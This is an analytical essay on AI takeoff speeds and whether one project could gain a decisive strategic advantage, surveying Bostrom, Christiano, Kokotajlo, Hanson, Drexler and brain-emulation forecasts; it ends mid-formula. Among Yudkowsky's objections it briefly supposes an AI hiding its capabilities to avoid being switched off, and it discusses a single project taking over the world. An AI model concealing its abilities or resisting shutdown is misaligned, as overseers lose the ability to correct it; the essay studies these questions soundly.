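Bostrom left the size of the winning project open. He thought a project that reached superintelligence by a route other than AI would probably have to be big. With AI, a small team might succeed if most of the insights were already in openly available research and only had to be put together. He also distinguished the people who work on a project from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, but very few of them had any say in how the atomic bombs were used. A large AI industry could likewise leave power with a handful of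 people.

Grace adds that the people who run an AI project may not decide what its AIs do. A company could sell versions of its system to many organisations, each of which would adapt it to its own goals. The company's AI might then do more work than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because the copies would not act together.

Governments could also change the outcome predicted by comparing the length of a lead with the length of a takeoff. Bostrom expected that major powers might monitor projects or take them over if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. A government would find it easier to nationalise the most successful projects than to ban every project. It could easily monitor a very large project but might never find a small one kept secret from the start. It might also miss the danger entirely, for example if companies and academics resisted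 the idea that their research was dangerous.

The effect on the race would depend on what the government did. Merging the two best labs would turn close rivals into a single project with a longer lead over the third-best lab. If the government instead seized the leader's work and shared it with other firms, the lead would end.

Bostrom's theory is therefore compatible with more than one of the four industry patterns. His historical examples suggest a few close rivals, and the small-team route allows for scattered projects. His theory doesn't require one clear leader before takeoff, so the absence of one doesn't contradict it.

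### Why Christiano expected weaker systems first

Christiano developed his side of the argument further four years later in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which begins with an old dispute among futurists over whether AGI will look like a breakthrough within a small group or a continuous acceleration spread across the broader economy. This framing combines the speed of a takeoff with its location. His own test for a slow takeoff concerns only speed. It requires world output to double over four years before it doubles in one year, and likewise over eight years before it doubles in two.

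The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, which means it grows a little under 3% a year. Doubling in eight years would take annual growth of about 9%, in four years 19%, in two years 41% and in one year 100%. Christiano expects the world economy to pass through these intermediate rates. In the fast takeoff he argues against, growth goes from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%.

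He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this earlier AI will already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. On this view, AI would have large effects sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because weaker systems would change the world before the most powerful ones arrived.

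Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees challenges this argument. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to make technology or do science, so it could easily miss a simple change that would have made them much better at both. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, so its sales jump as soon as it hires salespeople. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they are unlikely to overlook such an easy improvement for long.

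Christiano's argument about investment bears most directly on leads. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano says it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to spend half as much six months earlier on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and then collect six months of huge profits. He expects people to see powerful AI coming and invest heavily in it. A project could then surprise everyone only by finding something valuable that many rich and well-informed competitors had missed.

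If this is right, crowded investment should keep leads short, at least among the projects that can afford to compete. But if each new system costs much more than the last, competition may drive out all but a few very large firms while keeping those few close together. Of the four patterns, a few close rivals seems to fit the argument best, though this is an inference from it.

One small group might be alone in pursuing the method that turns out to matter, even in a crowded field, as in the scenario Byrnes defends. Christiano's argument makes this less likely, because investors have reason to look for neglected methods, but it's still possible.

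Yudkowsky disputed the inference that slightly weaker technology would have slightly weaker effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his point that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He also expected regulation to keep useful AI out of the economy, and said AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car. An AI might also hide how capable it was if it expected people to switch it off when they found out.

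The last two objections also weaken the case for short leads. Investors cannot respond to profits that regulators have prevented, or to abilities that an AI has hidden. But a good demonstration or a modest number of paying customers may be enough to attract competitors before world output doubles, even if regulation keeps the technology out of most of the economy. On this point, Christiano's argument about investment seems stronger than his forecast about economic growth.

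According to the same essay, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third. The essay also allows that a slow takeoff could have a few exceptionally powerful actors, including the American and Chinese governments and perhaps companies as large as Google. Christiano's view is therefore far from a prediction that thousands of equal projects will share control.

### A decisive lead in a gradual takeoff

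Even the takeoff that Christiano calls slow would last only a few years. In Bostrom's terms it is moderate, the case in which either one project or several might come out ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could win even in such a gradual, or "soft", takeoff. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave a probability of at least 30% that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it chose to use it.

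He began by estimating the military value of a thirty-year lead, using Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 90%. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He also noted that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concluded that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

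The usual objection is that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project can either publish its discoveries for everyone to use or hoard them for itself. The project with the biggest hoard can therefore draw on more discoveries than any other project, even if its rivals together make far more. He expected this advantage to let it grow its hoard faster than the second-place project could.

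Keeping discoveries secret helps a project only if they don't leak. Kokotajlo thought leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster along with AI progress, because they depend so much on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. He also thought a project could survive for about five years without selling its discoveries. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit and was costing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year.

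In the scenario he described, the leading companies stop publishing and the best of them begins with a one-year lead. Leaks, spying and sales reduce that to six months. By then, he wrote, six months would be worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. This is a slip, because a speed-up of 10 to 100 times makes six months worth 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would not meet his thirty-year standard unless progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, so his scenario works only in the faster part of his range.

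Readers, including Christiano, also objected to other parts of the argument. The thirty-year figure came from great powers, which already produced a large part of the world's output. A project spending a billion dollars a year has roughly 1/100,000 of that output, and its share would have to double almost seventeen times to match the world's. The argument mostly needs to explain how the project would grow that much.

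Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide to the ability to conquer. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of its wealth and ruled it within three years. When someone used the same example in Grace's reading group, critics pointed out that epidemics and many local allies had also helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo accepted the point about allies but said an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. The example shows that a small force can win with a suitable combination of advantages, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that happens, since Cortés is famous partly because his success was so unusual.

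The objection about money was harder to answer. If AI makes the whole economy grow very quickly, projects that sell their technology can spend the proceeds on more computing power. A secretive project will need more and more support from investors, whose wealth will soon be small by comparison unless it grows just as fast. Kokotajlo accepted much of this, and suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the booming economy to fund a secret project. A company might also sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This second suggestion makes the original argument more plausible, because the company can earn money while keeping its secrets.

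### How a lead can shrink by itself

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of his argument because he had confused the number of ideas a project is hoarding with the time its rival would need to catch up. The critics had missed this error, which turned out to be the most serious problem.

Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the second project lacks, and the second project gains 50 new ideas a year. The leader is two years ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times as fast, the second project gains 500 ideas a year, and a 100-idea lead lasts less than three months. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need to keep 1,000 ideas to itself.

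Whether it can do that depends on where its new ideas come from. The review compares two projects that make all their own discoveries to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The formula 2^(*L*/*D*) describes this situation. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from published research, it is as if a strong wind were providing most of the acceleration for both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the time gap shrinks dramatically.

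Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the 20th century. He had correctly assumed that a lead of a given length would become more valuable as progress sped up, but he had not accounted for the same acceleration making that lead harder to keep.

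In the formula, the gap between the two projects grows if *D*, the time it takes ability to double, falls proportionally faster than *L*, the lead. Suppose *D* drops from a year to two months. If a six-month lead stays the same, the gap rises from 1.4 times to 8 times. If the lead shrinks in proportion, to one month, the gap remains 1.4 times.

A reader suggested that a project's ability to take over the world might depend on its lead in ideas rather than its lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. It would support his original conclusion somewhat better, since the leader's hoard of secret ideas can keep growing while its time lead shrinks. But if the shared stock of ideas grows much faster than the hoard, the leader's secrets will be a shrinking share of what it knows, and the projects will become more alike unless some of those secrets are exceptionally valuable.

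The review does not rule out a single winner. Kokotajlo still thought that doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive strategic advantage. To predict how a race between AI labs would end, we would therefore need to know both how many months ahead the leader is and how much of its progress comes from its own unpublished work. Two labs six months apart will tend to converge as progress speeds up if both rely mainly on public research. If they rely mainly on their own secrets, the same six months could eventually put the leader ahead by a factor of eight or more.

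## Lumpy or smooth: innovations in Hanson, tasks in Drexler

A lab's lead depends on many things besides the share of its progress that it makes alone. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that affect how far one competitor gets ahead of the others, partly to show how much we should worry that a single competitor will dominate the next really big innovation. The list in his book with Yudkowsky has fifteen factors. Eight should widen the leader's margin, five should narrow it, and two could do either.

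| Factor | How it works | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Resource variance | Some competitors have far more resources than others | Wider |
| Cumulative advantage | Past wins help a competitor win again | Wider |
| Grab it first | Taking and defending a resource costs much less than it is worth | Wider |
| Competitor effort | Competitors work longer, or spend more, before anyone compares results | Wider |
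| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Wider |
| Legal barriers | The law stops competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs | Wider |
| Quality sensitivity | Small differences in quality move many customers | Wider |
| Network effects | Users prefer the product that other people use | Wider |
| Interdependence | Firms buy inputs from one another, so suppliers gain when a customer wins | Narrower |
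| Information leaks | Competitors find out what the best firm is doing and copy it | Narrower |
| Shared standards | Common designs make leaked information easier to use | Narrower |
| Antitrust | Society keeps a few firms from winning too much | Narrower |
| Niche density | Each competitor can adapt to a different niche | Narrower |
| Competitor count | More competitors take part | Narrower over the second best, wider over the average |
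| Sharing deals | Firms that own parts of each other mind losing less, but also share more | Either |

Hanson did not say which way quality sensitivity and network effects work, so their places in the table are an inference.

Hanson used the list to explain why our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less unequal results among competitors. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people had come to share more standards, and he thought this boded well for the future.

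Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and suggested eight more, many of which Hanson worked into the list. Two of Yudkowsky's additions were especially important to his theory. "Structure variance" is how differently the competitors are designed, and "recursivity" is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for that competitor or changes its design. He thought these two, together with cumulative advantage, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity. The two men agreed on which factors to measure but disagreed about their size, and Hanson saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams that build tools.

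### From lumps to leads

Lumpy design became Hanson's main theme in later years. Innovation is lumpy if most progress comes from a few large advances, and smooth if most comes from many small ones. A simple model shows how this affects the distance between two labs.

Suppose two labs each make discoveries at random, *r* of them a year on average, and each discovery is worth 1/*r* of a year's progress. Both labs then advance at the same average speed, whatever the size of their discoveries. Over *T* years a lab makes *rT* discoveries on average. If the discoveries happen independently and at a steady average rate, the variance of their number is also *rT*, so the variance of the lab's progress is *rT*/*r*², or *T*/*r*. If the labs are independent of each other, the variance of the gap between them is twice that. The gap then has a standard deviation of √(2*T*/*r*) years, and it will be smaller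 than that about two times out of three.

| Discoveries a year | Typical gap after one year | Typical gap after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 38 months |
| 10 | 5 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 1.7 months | 3.8 months |
| 1,000 | 0.5 months | 1.2 months |

Luck alone can put one of two equal labs more than three years ahead when progress comes from one big discovery a year, but good and bad luck mostly cancel out when it comes from a hundred small ones.

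The model also quantifies some of Hanson's other factors. If two labs each make a hundred discoveries a year, the leader is on average three months ahead after five years. With ten such labs, the leader is about six weeks ahead of the second and four months ahead of the average. Resources can matter more than luck, because a consistently faster lab's lead grows in proportion to time, while a lead from luck grows only with the square root of time.

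The model leaves out recursivity, since *r* stays the same whatever a lab has already found. If each discovery sped up the next, a lab that got lucky early would also make its later discoveries faster, and the gaps would be larger than in the table.

It also makes all discoveries the same size, but real ones vary. Suppose nine-tenths of a lab's progress comes from a hundred small discoveries a year, and the remaining tenth from a rare big one that is worth a year's progress and turns up about once a decade. Most of the value then comes from small innovations, as Hanson says. But over five years, two such labs will make the same number of big discoveries (usually none) in slightly less than half of cases. In the rest, one lab will probably be ahead by about a year or more. The typical size of an innovation is therefore a poor guide to leads, which depend on how large the largest innovations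 are and whether the lab that makes them can keep them to itself.

### Copying makes lumpy progress look smooth

Suppose each lab can copy anything the other discovers after a fixed delay. The follower will be able to do whatever the leader can do today once that delay has passed, so the leader's time lead can't exceed the delay. If copying takes four months, the lead is at most four months, even if progress consists of one enormous discovery a year.

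A gap of about four months after five years could therefore mean that the labs make a hundred small discoveries a year and never copy each other, or that they make one large discovery a year and copy it promptly. The size of the gap alone can't distinguish these cases, but how it changes over time is more informative. Without copying, a lead from luck tends to grow slowly, to between seven and eight months after twenty years at a hundred discoveries a year. With large discoveries and fast copying, one lab will suddenly be able to do something new and the others will follow within months.

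A local takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky described requires a large advance that others cannot copy in time. Hanson's forecast requires only that advances be small or copying be fast. If the labs stay close because they copy each other, he will have been right about the rivalry even if he was wrong about lumpiness. But even fast copying would come too late if the takeoff were shorter than the copying delay.

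### Hanson's evidence for small innovations

Hanson's belief in small innovations comes largely from watching how tools develop. In the 2008 debate, he doubted that Engelbart's team would have done much better if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. A useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

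In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson used the speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800 as an example of how innovation progresses. Neither measure rose perfectly smoothly, but the biggest jumps account for only a small part of the total rise. He said research on innovation in general finds the same pattern of many small improvements and a few bigger ones. Even a big idea usually needs many small matching ideas before it works, which spreads its effect over time.

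AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives some independent support, since it finds that large jumps in technology have been rare. But it treats separately the cases in which a measure of progress starts from zero, because the first device of a new kind then counts as infinitely many years of progress in one step. A reader of Hanson's blog made a similar point about the atomic bomb. The many improvements that led to it added nothing to the size of the explosion until, together, they took it from zero to the equivalent of some 20,000 tonnes of TNT. If AI research has a threshold like that, a smooth flow of small discoveries could still produce a sudden jump in what the leading project can do.

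Hanson had a second reason to think that AlphaGo Zero gave little support to Yudkowsky's case. He argued that one large earthquake should not much change your estimate of how earthquakes vary in size, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He accepted that DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaGo, was a lump, but no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. He also recalled an analysis in which AlphaGo was ahead of the trend over time but on trend for the computing power it used. If that is right, part of what looked like a sudden insight came from a large budget, which counts as resource variance in his list.

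### The citation test

In 2018 Hanson said he would change his mind if a few recent machine learning papers had an unusually large share of the field's citations, as he would expect if AI progress were unusually lumpy. In most disciplines, dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives almost the same distribution, which is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Hanson expected machine learning to follow that distribution too.

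Hanson published no figures for machine learning with the test, and a year and a half later he told AI Impacts that he would like much more precise data on how lumpy algorithmic progress is. One paper's citation count does not show how citations are distributed across a whole field. The 2017 paper on the transformer now has well over 100,000 citations, which is extreme, but other fields have outliers as large. Oliver Lowry's 1951 paper on measuring protein has more than 300,000.

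Even with good data, the test would have serious weaknesses. The first is that the curve hardly varies between fields. Hanson took this to mean that research is about equally lumpy everywhere, but told AI Impacts that lumpiness might still vary "in some more fundamental sense". He had also considered, but thought unlikely, that citations follow a discovery's rank within its field rather than its real size. If they do, the best paper of the year would get about the same share of citations whether it was a major advance or a minor one, and machine learning would produce an ordinary curve however lumpy its progress was.

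The citation curve also leaves out the number of discoveries, which has a large effect on leads. Two fields can have the same curve but very different numbers of important discoveries. Researchers who have fitted the curve find that the top tenth of papers get a little under half of all citations. If discoveries in the model above varied in size as much as papers vary in citations, the typical gap at a hundred discoveries a year would roughly double, from 3.8 months to a little over seven. But going from a hundred discoveries a year to one would increase the gap tenfold.

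A citation shows that someone else has used an idea. Lowry's method was a large advance as measured by citations, but it gave his laboratory no lasting lead because every other laboratory could use it too. Similarly, Google developed the transformer, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The discoveries that could put one lab far ahead are the ones it keeps secret, which nobody can cite. Very lumpy citations in AI would therefore count against Hanson's view that advances are small, but would also be evidence of the sharing he expects to keep rivals close.

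### The value of a better design

Hanson told AI Impacts that a more direct test would be to measure how much a system's overall design, or architecture, matters. In his years as an AI researcher, he had seen many papers with a diagram of boxes and arrows that was supposed to explain why a system worked. He believed that good systems were good mostly because somebody had put a lot of work into the details. Researchers could check this by building systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, then comparing the results. A better architecture that improves performance by 10% is worth having but will not transform the race, while one that improves it by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put whoever finds it that far ahead.

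By May 2022, when he wrote *Foom Update*, Hanson had moved a little. He accepted that the new AI systems suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though not obviously more than in earlier AI. He added that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, and counted this as weak evidence against a future in which one system is vastly better than the rest. The evidence is indeed weak, because if the leading developers all use similar architectures, their closeness reflects how well the designs spread and is very little guide to how much those designs improve performance.

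Hanson also argued, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), that a single product can improve in jumps, but jumps in many narrow technologies add up to smoother change in the broad category that contains them. The model produces the same effect. Suppose human-level AI requires a hundred kinds of mental task, and each kind advances through one large discovery a year that helps with nothing else. After five years, two independent labs would typically be more than three years apart on any one task, but less than four months apart on the average of all hundred.

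If one discovery improves all hundred tasks at once, this averaging disappears. Hanson doubted such discoveries were likely, because he thinks of intelligence as a large collection of tools, most of them useful for only some jobs. He told AI Impacts that a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann might have had 100,000 things that worked better than in other people, rather than the five that people are tempted to suppose. General language models are some evidence against this view, since a better training method can improve many of their skills together. Hanson's case for smooth progress therefore depends partly on how separate the tasks are.

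### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued mainly about tasks. Earlier writers had usually pictured advanced AI as an AGI agent, a single system that pursues goals in the world and improves itself. Drexler instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a particular job. Together they can do everything an AGI could, because one of the services is developing new services.

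In Drexler's account, progress becomes very rapid because advances in AI will make it possible to automate or speed up every human task, a bit at a time. That includes the parts of AI research that people still do, so advances in AI will also speed up all of AI research. Machines were already doing small parts of that work in 2017, such as searching for better network designs, though people still had to decide where to search. This process doesn't require a program to rewrite itself. Stable systems build other stable systems, and the technology as a whole improves.

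Drexler's services can have broad knowledge and still perform narrow tasks. Translation was one of his main examples. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would still only translate. He saw little reason to have a translation system also do AI research, and expected the most useful systems to be ones that developers had tested for a specific purpose.

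In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (February 2019), Hanson connected the two theories. He observed that Drexler makes "a somewhat similar anti-lumpiness argument", but about tasks instead of innovations. A task is lumpy if splitting it among several services would make the work much less efficient. Either kind of lumpiness can occur without the other. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold was a large advance in predicting protein shapes, but it gave the company no lead in translation.

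Combining the two kinds gives four possible industries. A later reader derived the table, assuming that general systems are expensive enough to keep most firms out.

| | Separate systems do most tasks best | One general system does most tasks best |
|---|---|---|
| Advances are small, or rivals copy them quickly | Many specialised suppliers | A few close rivals |
| Advances are large and stay secret | A different leader in each speciality | One clear leader |

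Hanson's views put him in the upper left. In an exchange about DeepMind's Go programs, he reasoned that if AGI was like other software, a great many teams would build it, probably in many firms and with much sharing, and none would be very far ahead. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* describes many competing suppliers whose systems have similar prices and abilities, are about as specialised as human workers, and differ mainly in the tasks they do. It dates from 2022, so it should not count as a forecast made before the industry appeared.

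Drexler's theory is about the structure of AI systems, and one company could own all the services it describes. Google already offered translation, image recognition and internet search when he was writing. He held that automated research is compatible with "both strong and weak centralization", and that accelerating progress could lead to strong centralization. His theory implies many specialised suppliers only if we add that different firms will own the different services. Hanson added this, at least partly, when he described the services as "often supplied by separate firms".

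Some of Drexler's own reasoning suggests that large developers would have an advantage. He wanted to separate the development of AI from its use, partly because a developer can then use far more computing power and data to build a service than running it requires. A company with a fleet of self-driving cars could learn from millions of miles of driving a day, and he thought this could give centralised development a decisive advantage. If so, each service might have only one or two strong suppliers, and a firm with a large data centre could develop many services.

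### Would one system do everything better?

Drexler's critics mostly disputed that services would stay separate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, cited deep learning as counterevidence. He argued that single networks trained "end to end", from raw input to final output, had beaten systems made of separately designed parts in computer vision and language, and seemed to be starting to do so in robotics. Shah agreed that services would come first, because structured methods work sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single AGI agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

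Shah's evidence was about single tasks. When Google replaced the separate stages of its translation software with one neural network in 2016, the network still only translated. Drexler accepted this kind of change, since he held that end-to-end training is compatible with services and that broad ability comes from combining well-focused skills. Shah's argument also required that one network would be best at many different tasks, which was much less certain in early 2019.

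Richard Ngo talked with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), but remained sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions. His objections, some of which Hanson also quotes, are more directly about combining tasks. Ngo argued that many complex jobs do not divide neatly into separate parts, and that if several services need similar abilities, merging them would probably be more efficient than building those abilities several times. He added that people who insist on understanding how all the parts fit together may lose to competitors who don't. He expected unified agents to overtake collections of services eventually.

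Peter McCluskey, another reader of the report, was mildly persuaded by Drexler but worried about delays from human checking. If people break the search for a cancer cure into smaller goals and approve each one, the cure might come hours or months later than from a single agent. He was not sure this delay would be enough to make anyone use an agent instead, but he thought it was close enough to be unsettling.

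Hanson answered the critics with the economics of firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant companies, which many people found plausible, but most scholars no longer think that unregulated firms would grow so large. Making something is better for a company than buying it when the work needs close coordination with the company's main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought the critics were repeating the old mistake about giant firms and also making a beginner's mistake about software by underestimating how much internal structure a large program needs.

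His comparison is useful, but the make-or-buy argument is about whether one company would do all the work itself, while Shah and Ngo were asking whether one trained system would do many tasks better than several systems could. One very general system could serve thousands of separate companies, each buying access because training its own would cost too much.

### General models and the products built on them

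This is close to how the language model business developed. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sell access to general models, and many more firms build products on them. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, began by building on OpenAI's models. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, started in 2021 with an OpenAI model, and since late 2024 its users have also been able to choose models from Anthropic and Google.

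About the models themselves, the critics were closer to the truth than Drexler. A company that sells only translation has to compete with a general model that its customers may already be paying for. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models, a single general technology, could provide many different services. He also accepted that language models had considerably weakened, but not destroyed, his argument that putting so many abilities into one system would be needlessly complicated.

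The products fit Drexler's theory better. Developers adapt a general model to a particular job with extra training or instructions, connect it to search engines and databases, and test it for that job. Drexler also allowed for a service that coordinates all the others and gives the user one way to reach them, so a single chat window is not evidence against his theory. But in much of today's industry, many of the services run on the same underlying model. If that model improves, all of them may improve on the same day, and they all need another supplier if its maker withdraws it.

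Of the four patterns, the models look like a few close rivals, and the products built on them look like many specialised suppliers. Hanson's make-or-buy argument explains part of why the products follow that pattern. A law firm's software supplier does not need to train a frontier model, because it can buy access through a simple contract, paying by the amount of text, and several labs offer something similar. If only one lab had a good enough model, the supplier would be in a much weaker position, since that lab could raise its price or offer the legal software itself.

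Model makers also sell finished products. Anthropic offers its own programming assistant, Claude Code, while selling the same models to companies that make competing assistants. How much of the product business the labs eventually take over is a separate question from how close they are to one another in capability. Three equally good labs could take over most of their customers' markets, and a lab far ahead of its rivals could decide that selling access to everyone is more profitable.

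## If brain emulation had come first

Hanson's most exact forecast of a lead was about brain emulations, or ems. In 2008 he wrote that the first project to build a working em would hardly be "much more than a year ahead" of its closest competitor. An em's makers could copy intelligence from a scanned brain without understanding it, so the number of deep insights AI research still lacks would matter much less. Hanson called this the AI scenario he understood best.

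### Three technologies

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out what an em would require. Anders Sandberg was then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, where the two had held a workshop the year before with neuroscientists, computer experts and Hanson.

To scan a brain, technicians would first preserve it, cut it up and image it finely enough to follow its thinnest fibres. The consensus at the workshop was that the images would need a resolution of 5 nanometres in two directions and 50 in the third. Turning the images into a model then requires software that can trace every cell and find every connection, and neuroscientists who know how each type of cell responds to its inputs. They don't need to know why a brain region is organised as it is. Finally, a computer has to run the model, along with a simple body and surroundings.

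The size of that computer depends on how much detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom extended two trends in the price of computing, a cautious one for ordinary computers and an optimistic one for supercomputers, to estimate when $1 million would buy a large enough computer.

| What the model keeps track of | Operations a second | Cautious date | Optimistic date |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
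| The electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| The chemistry inside each part as well | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

A project with a billion dollars could have the same computer 19 years earlier on the cautious trend and 11 years earlier on the optimistic one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human ems should be possible before mid-century if the level of detail in the second row is sufficient.

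The cautious trend has held up better. Frontier, an American machine, was the first on the official ranking of supercomputers to pass 10^18 operations a second. It did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. On the cautious trend, a billion dollars would have bought that much computing in 2023, and on the optimistic one in 2008. (AI chips now do less precise arithmetic much more cheaply.)

The three technologies are funded differently. Computers improve because millions of people buy them, while microscopes and brain models depend mostly on research grants. Hardly anyone outside brain emulation needs to process enough tissue to cover whole brains or work out from images how every synapse functions, so Sandberg and Bostrom thought progress on these tasks would be the hardest to forecast.

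### Why the last technology matters

Two years later, Sandberg worked on a related problem with Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). The paper starts from the argument that cheap hardware will probably bring human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg summarized their reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

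If the software is ready before the hardware, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, so growth will begin at the pace of hardware improvements. If the hardware is ready first, it will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing software. Once they find it, they can run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones. Shulman and Sandberg expected this second case to be sudden and to favour whoever got there first. Sandberg added that such a "hardware overhang" could occur with brain emulations too.

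*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) used these possibilities to estimate when the first em would arrive. For each of 100,000 simulated histories, a program randomly chose how much detail an em needs, usually close to the second row of the table, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Serious work on scanning whole brains would begin at some point in the next thirty years and take about ten more, give or take ten. Sandberg allowed a much wider spread for interpreting the scans, with a standard deviation of thirty years. The first em arrived once computing, scanning and scan interpretation were all ready.

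In the model's histories that produced a brain emulation, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% were before 2040.

| Last to arrive | Share of histories | Ems that $1 million would run at that point | Likely effect on leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | One at most | Plenty of warning, and an advantage for the biggest budget |
| Models of brain cells | 35% | Often thousands, sometimes billions | A sudden lead that lasts as long as the secret |
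| Scanning | 8% | Often thousands, sometimes billions | Many copies of a few people, made by the first to scan them |

The last column is partly an inference. Sandberg noted that the case in the first row would come with a long warning period, during which emulations of small animals would already work, and that the case in the second row could involve a sudden breakthrough.

In the first row's scenario, price trends imply that a project with twice its rival's budget could afford the necessary computer one to two years sooner. The rival could stay close only by raising more money, which would be easier because everyone could see the em coming well in advance.

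Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses, and its results change a good deal with the computing trend. With an older set of prices, the median date was 2059 and cell models came last in 51% of histories. With a simple exponential trend, the median was 2115 and computing nearly always came last.

### Hanson's race to the first em

Hanson described the race to build ems in "Emulations Go Foom", a post in his book with Yudkowsky. He estimated that the exclusive right to make ems for less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Society might therefore gain from a project with a 1% chance of success even if it cost a trillion. Hanson doubted that anyone who controlled that much money would believe in such a project, but once the cost fell below a billion, he expected dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within a decade and show the others what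 to avoid.

Hanson expected the first group with a clearly sane and cooperative em to have a lead of about a year, for two reasons. Rivals might have to retool before they could copy the successful em if there were many ways to build one, but he couldn't imagine that many. He also expected news of the success to attract enormous investment.

The dozens of early groups matter less to this result than one might expect. If fifty groups each have an independent 1% chance, at least one will succeed about 40% of the time. If at least one succeeds, the chance that another does too is less than one in four. The close rivals would have to come mostly from copying and from the investment that follows the first success. A project that kept its success secret might stay ahead for much longer than a year.

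Hanson expected secrecy to be difficult. After building an em, the leader would try to make it cheaper. He thought the first several orders of magnitude in savings would come easily, mostly from many small improvements, but that further savings would soon become hard to find. Once ems cost much less than the workers in some profession, he thought the leader would find the revenue from selling them irresistible, even if sales led to more leaks. Customers and regulators might take months or years to accept ems. In that time, a second team could be the first to sell them, and a third could be the first to make them really cheap.

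He expected inequality. The winner might earn trillions, and the leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after starting the Industrial Revolution. But he thought leaks would keep any project from getting far enough ahead to take over the world.

Hanson expected an em economy to double at least once a month. A project that kept its full one-year lead while its productivity doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as productive as its rival. The lead would stay modest only if leaks shrank it before growth sped up.

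### A project that can copy its researchers

Shulman replied the same day, describing how the leader could widen its lead. Once running an em costs less than hiring a human engineer, the project can scan its best engineers and run the emulations at high speed until they have learned whatever it needs. It can then make as many copies as its computers can run, so hardware limits its research instead of the supply of experts.

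He described this with three quantities. The project's knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years it has spent improving its ems. Its hardware, *h*, stays fixed in the short run. Its efficiency, *e*, is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as the project learns more. Knowledge then grows at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

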